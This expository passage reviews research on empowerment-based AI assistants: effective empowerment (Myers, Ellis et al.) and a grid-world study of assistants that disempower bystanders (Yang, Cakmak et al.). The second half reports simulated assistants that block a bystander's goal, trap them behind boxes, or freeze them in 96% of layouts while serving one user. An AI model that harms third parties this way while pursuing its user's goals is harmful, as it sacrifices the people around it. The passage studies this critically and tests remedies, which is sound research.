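*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (Myers, Ellis and colleagues, 2024) partly addresses this problem. Ordinary empowerment counts everything a person could do, while the paper's measure, *effective empowerment*, is how much information the person's actual choices carry about later states. If someone can go through five doors but uses only two, equally often, ordinary empowerment is 2.32 bits and effective empowerment is 1 bit. Locking the three unused doors lowers ordinary empowerment but not effective empowerment, so the assistant can concentrate on the options the person uses.

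They also prove that, over a long enough horizon, effective empowerment gives a lower bound on the square of the average reward that people receive. The proof assumes that people choose better actions more often than worse ones and that every state can eventually be reached. It also assumes that people's reward functions are spread evenly over all the possibilities, which is much less plausible, since few people want to be stuck behind a box, for example. The bound is on an average over many possible goals, so it doesn't guarantee that the assistant will help a particular person with their goal.

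A new problem with effective empowerment is that the assistant gets no credit for making a person's habitual choices possible, because a choice that never varies carries no information. The theorem deals with this by considering people whose goals vary, but a robot that helps one person with fixed habits might not encounter that variety.

In simulation, the method outperformed earlier methods on harder versions of Du and colleagues' grid, and it also worked in Overcooked, a cooperative cooking game. Several of the same researchers later applied the idea to language models in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, which *The Geometry of Empowerment* (2026) cites.

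### The person next to the user

An assistant that serves its user well may still harm someone else. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, tested this on five-by-five grids with walls and movable boxes. A user and a bystander each walked to their own goal, which reappeared elsewhere when they reached it. The assistant learned either to maximise the user's empowerment or to help with the user's inferred goal, and neither objective included the bystander.

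The researchers counted the bystander as disempowered if their total empowerment was lower than it would have been with an assistant that acted at random. They tried 100 random layouts for each of four kinds of assistant:

| What the assistant can do | Bystander disempowered, empowerment objective (%) | Bystander disempowered, inferred goal (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43 | 49 |
| Push and pull boxes next to it | 56 | 61 |
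| Move any box | 31 | 58 |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27 | 96 |

Inferring the user's goal was at least as bad in every row, so the problem isn't specific to empowerment. The differences in the first two rows could be due to chance, but those in the other two are too large for that. Yang and colleagues suggest that the goal-inferring assistant froze the bystander because it treated their movements as interference. The other assistant estimated empowerment on the assumption that the bystander would move at random, so it had less reason to stop them. More capable assistants therefore aren't always worse for bystanders.

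The middling percentages are hard to interpret because this definition counts any drop, however small. An assistant with no consistent effect on the bystander could also score around 50% if the estimates were noisy. The layouts also tended to start with the user hemmed in and the bystander's route clear, which gave the bystander more to lose. It is much harder to explain the 96% in these ways.

The harm arose differently in each case. An assistant that could only push boxes ended up standing on the bystander's goal for the rest of the run. Another assistant moved boxes to form a narrow gap and then stood in it. In a third layout, the bystander started trapped in a corner, and the assistant never moved the box because doing so wouldn't have helped the user.

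An obvious remedy is to maximise the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. Yang and colleagues tried this in 106 layouts where an assistant serving only the user had disempowered the bystander. The combined objective raised the bystander's empowerment in 52% of them and made no significant difference in the rest, but the user reached their goal less often. The assistant also needs to know what actions each bystander can take, which becomes unrealistic in a crowd. And someone has to decide how much each person's control should count. Yang and colleagues weighted the two people equally, and say there is no ground truth about whom to prioritise.
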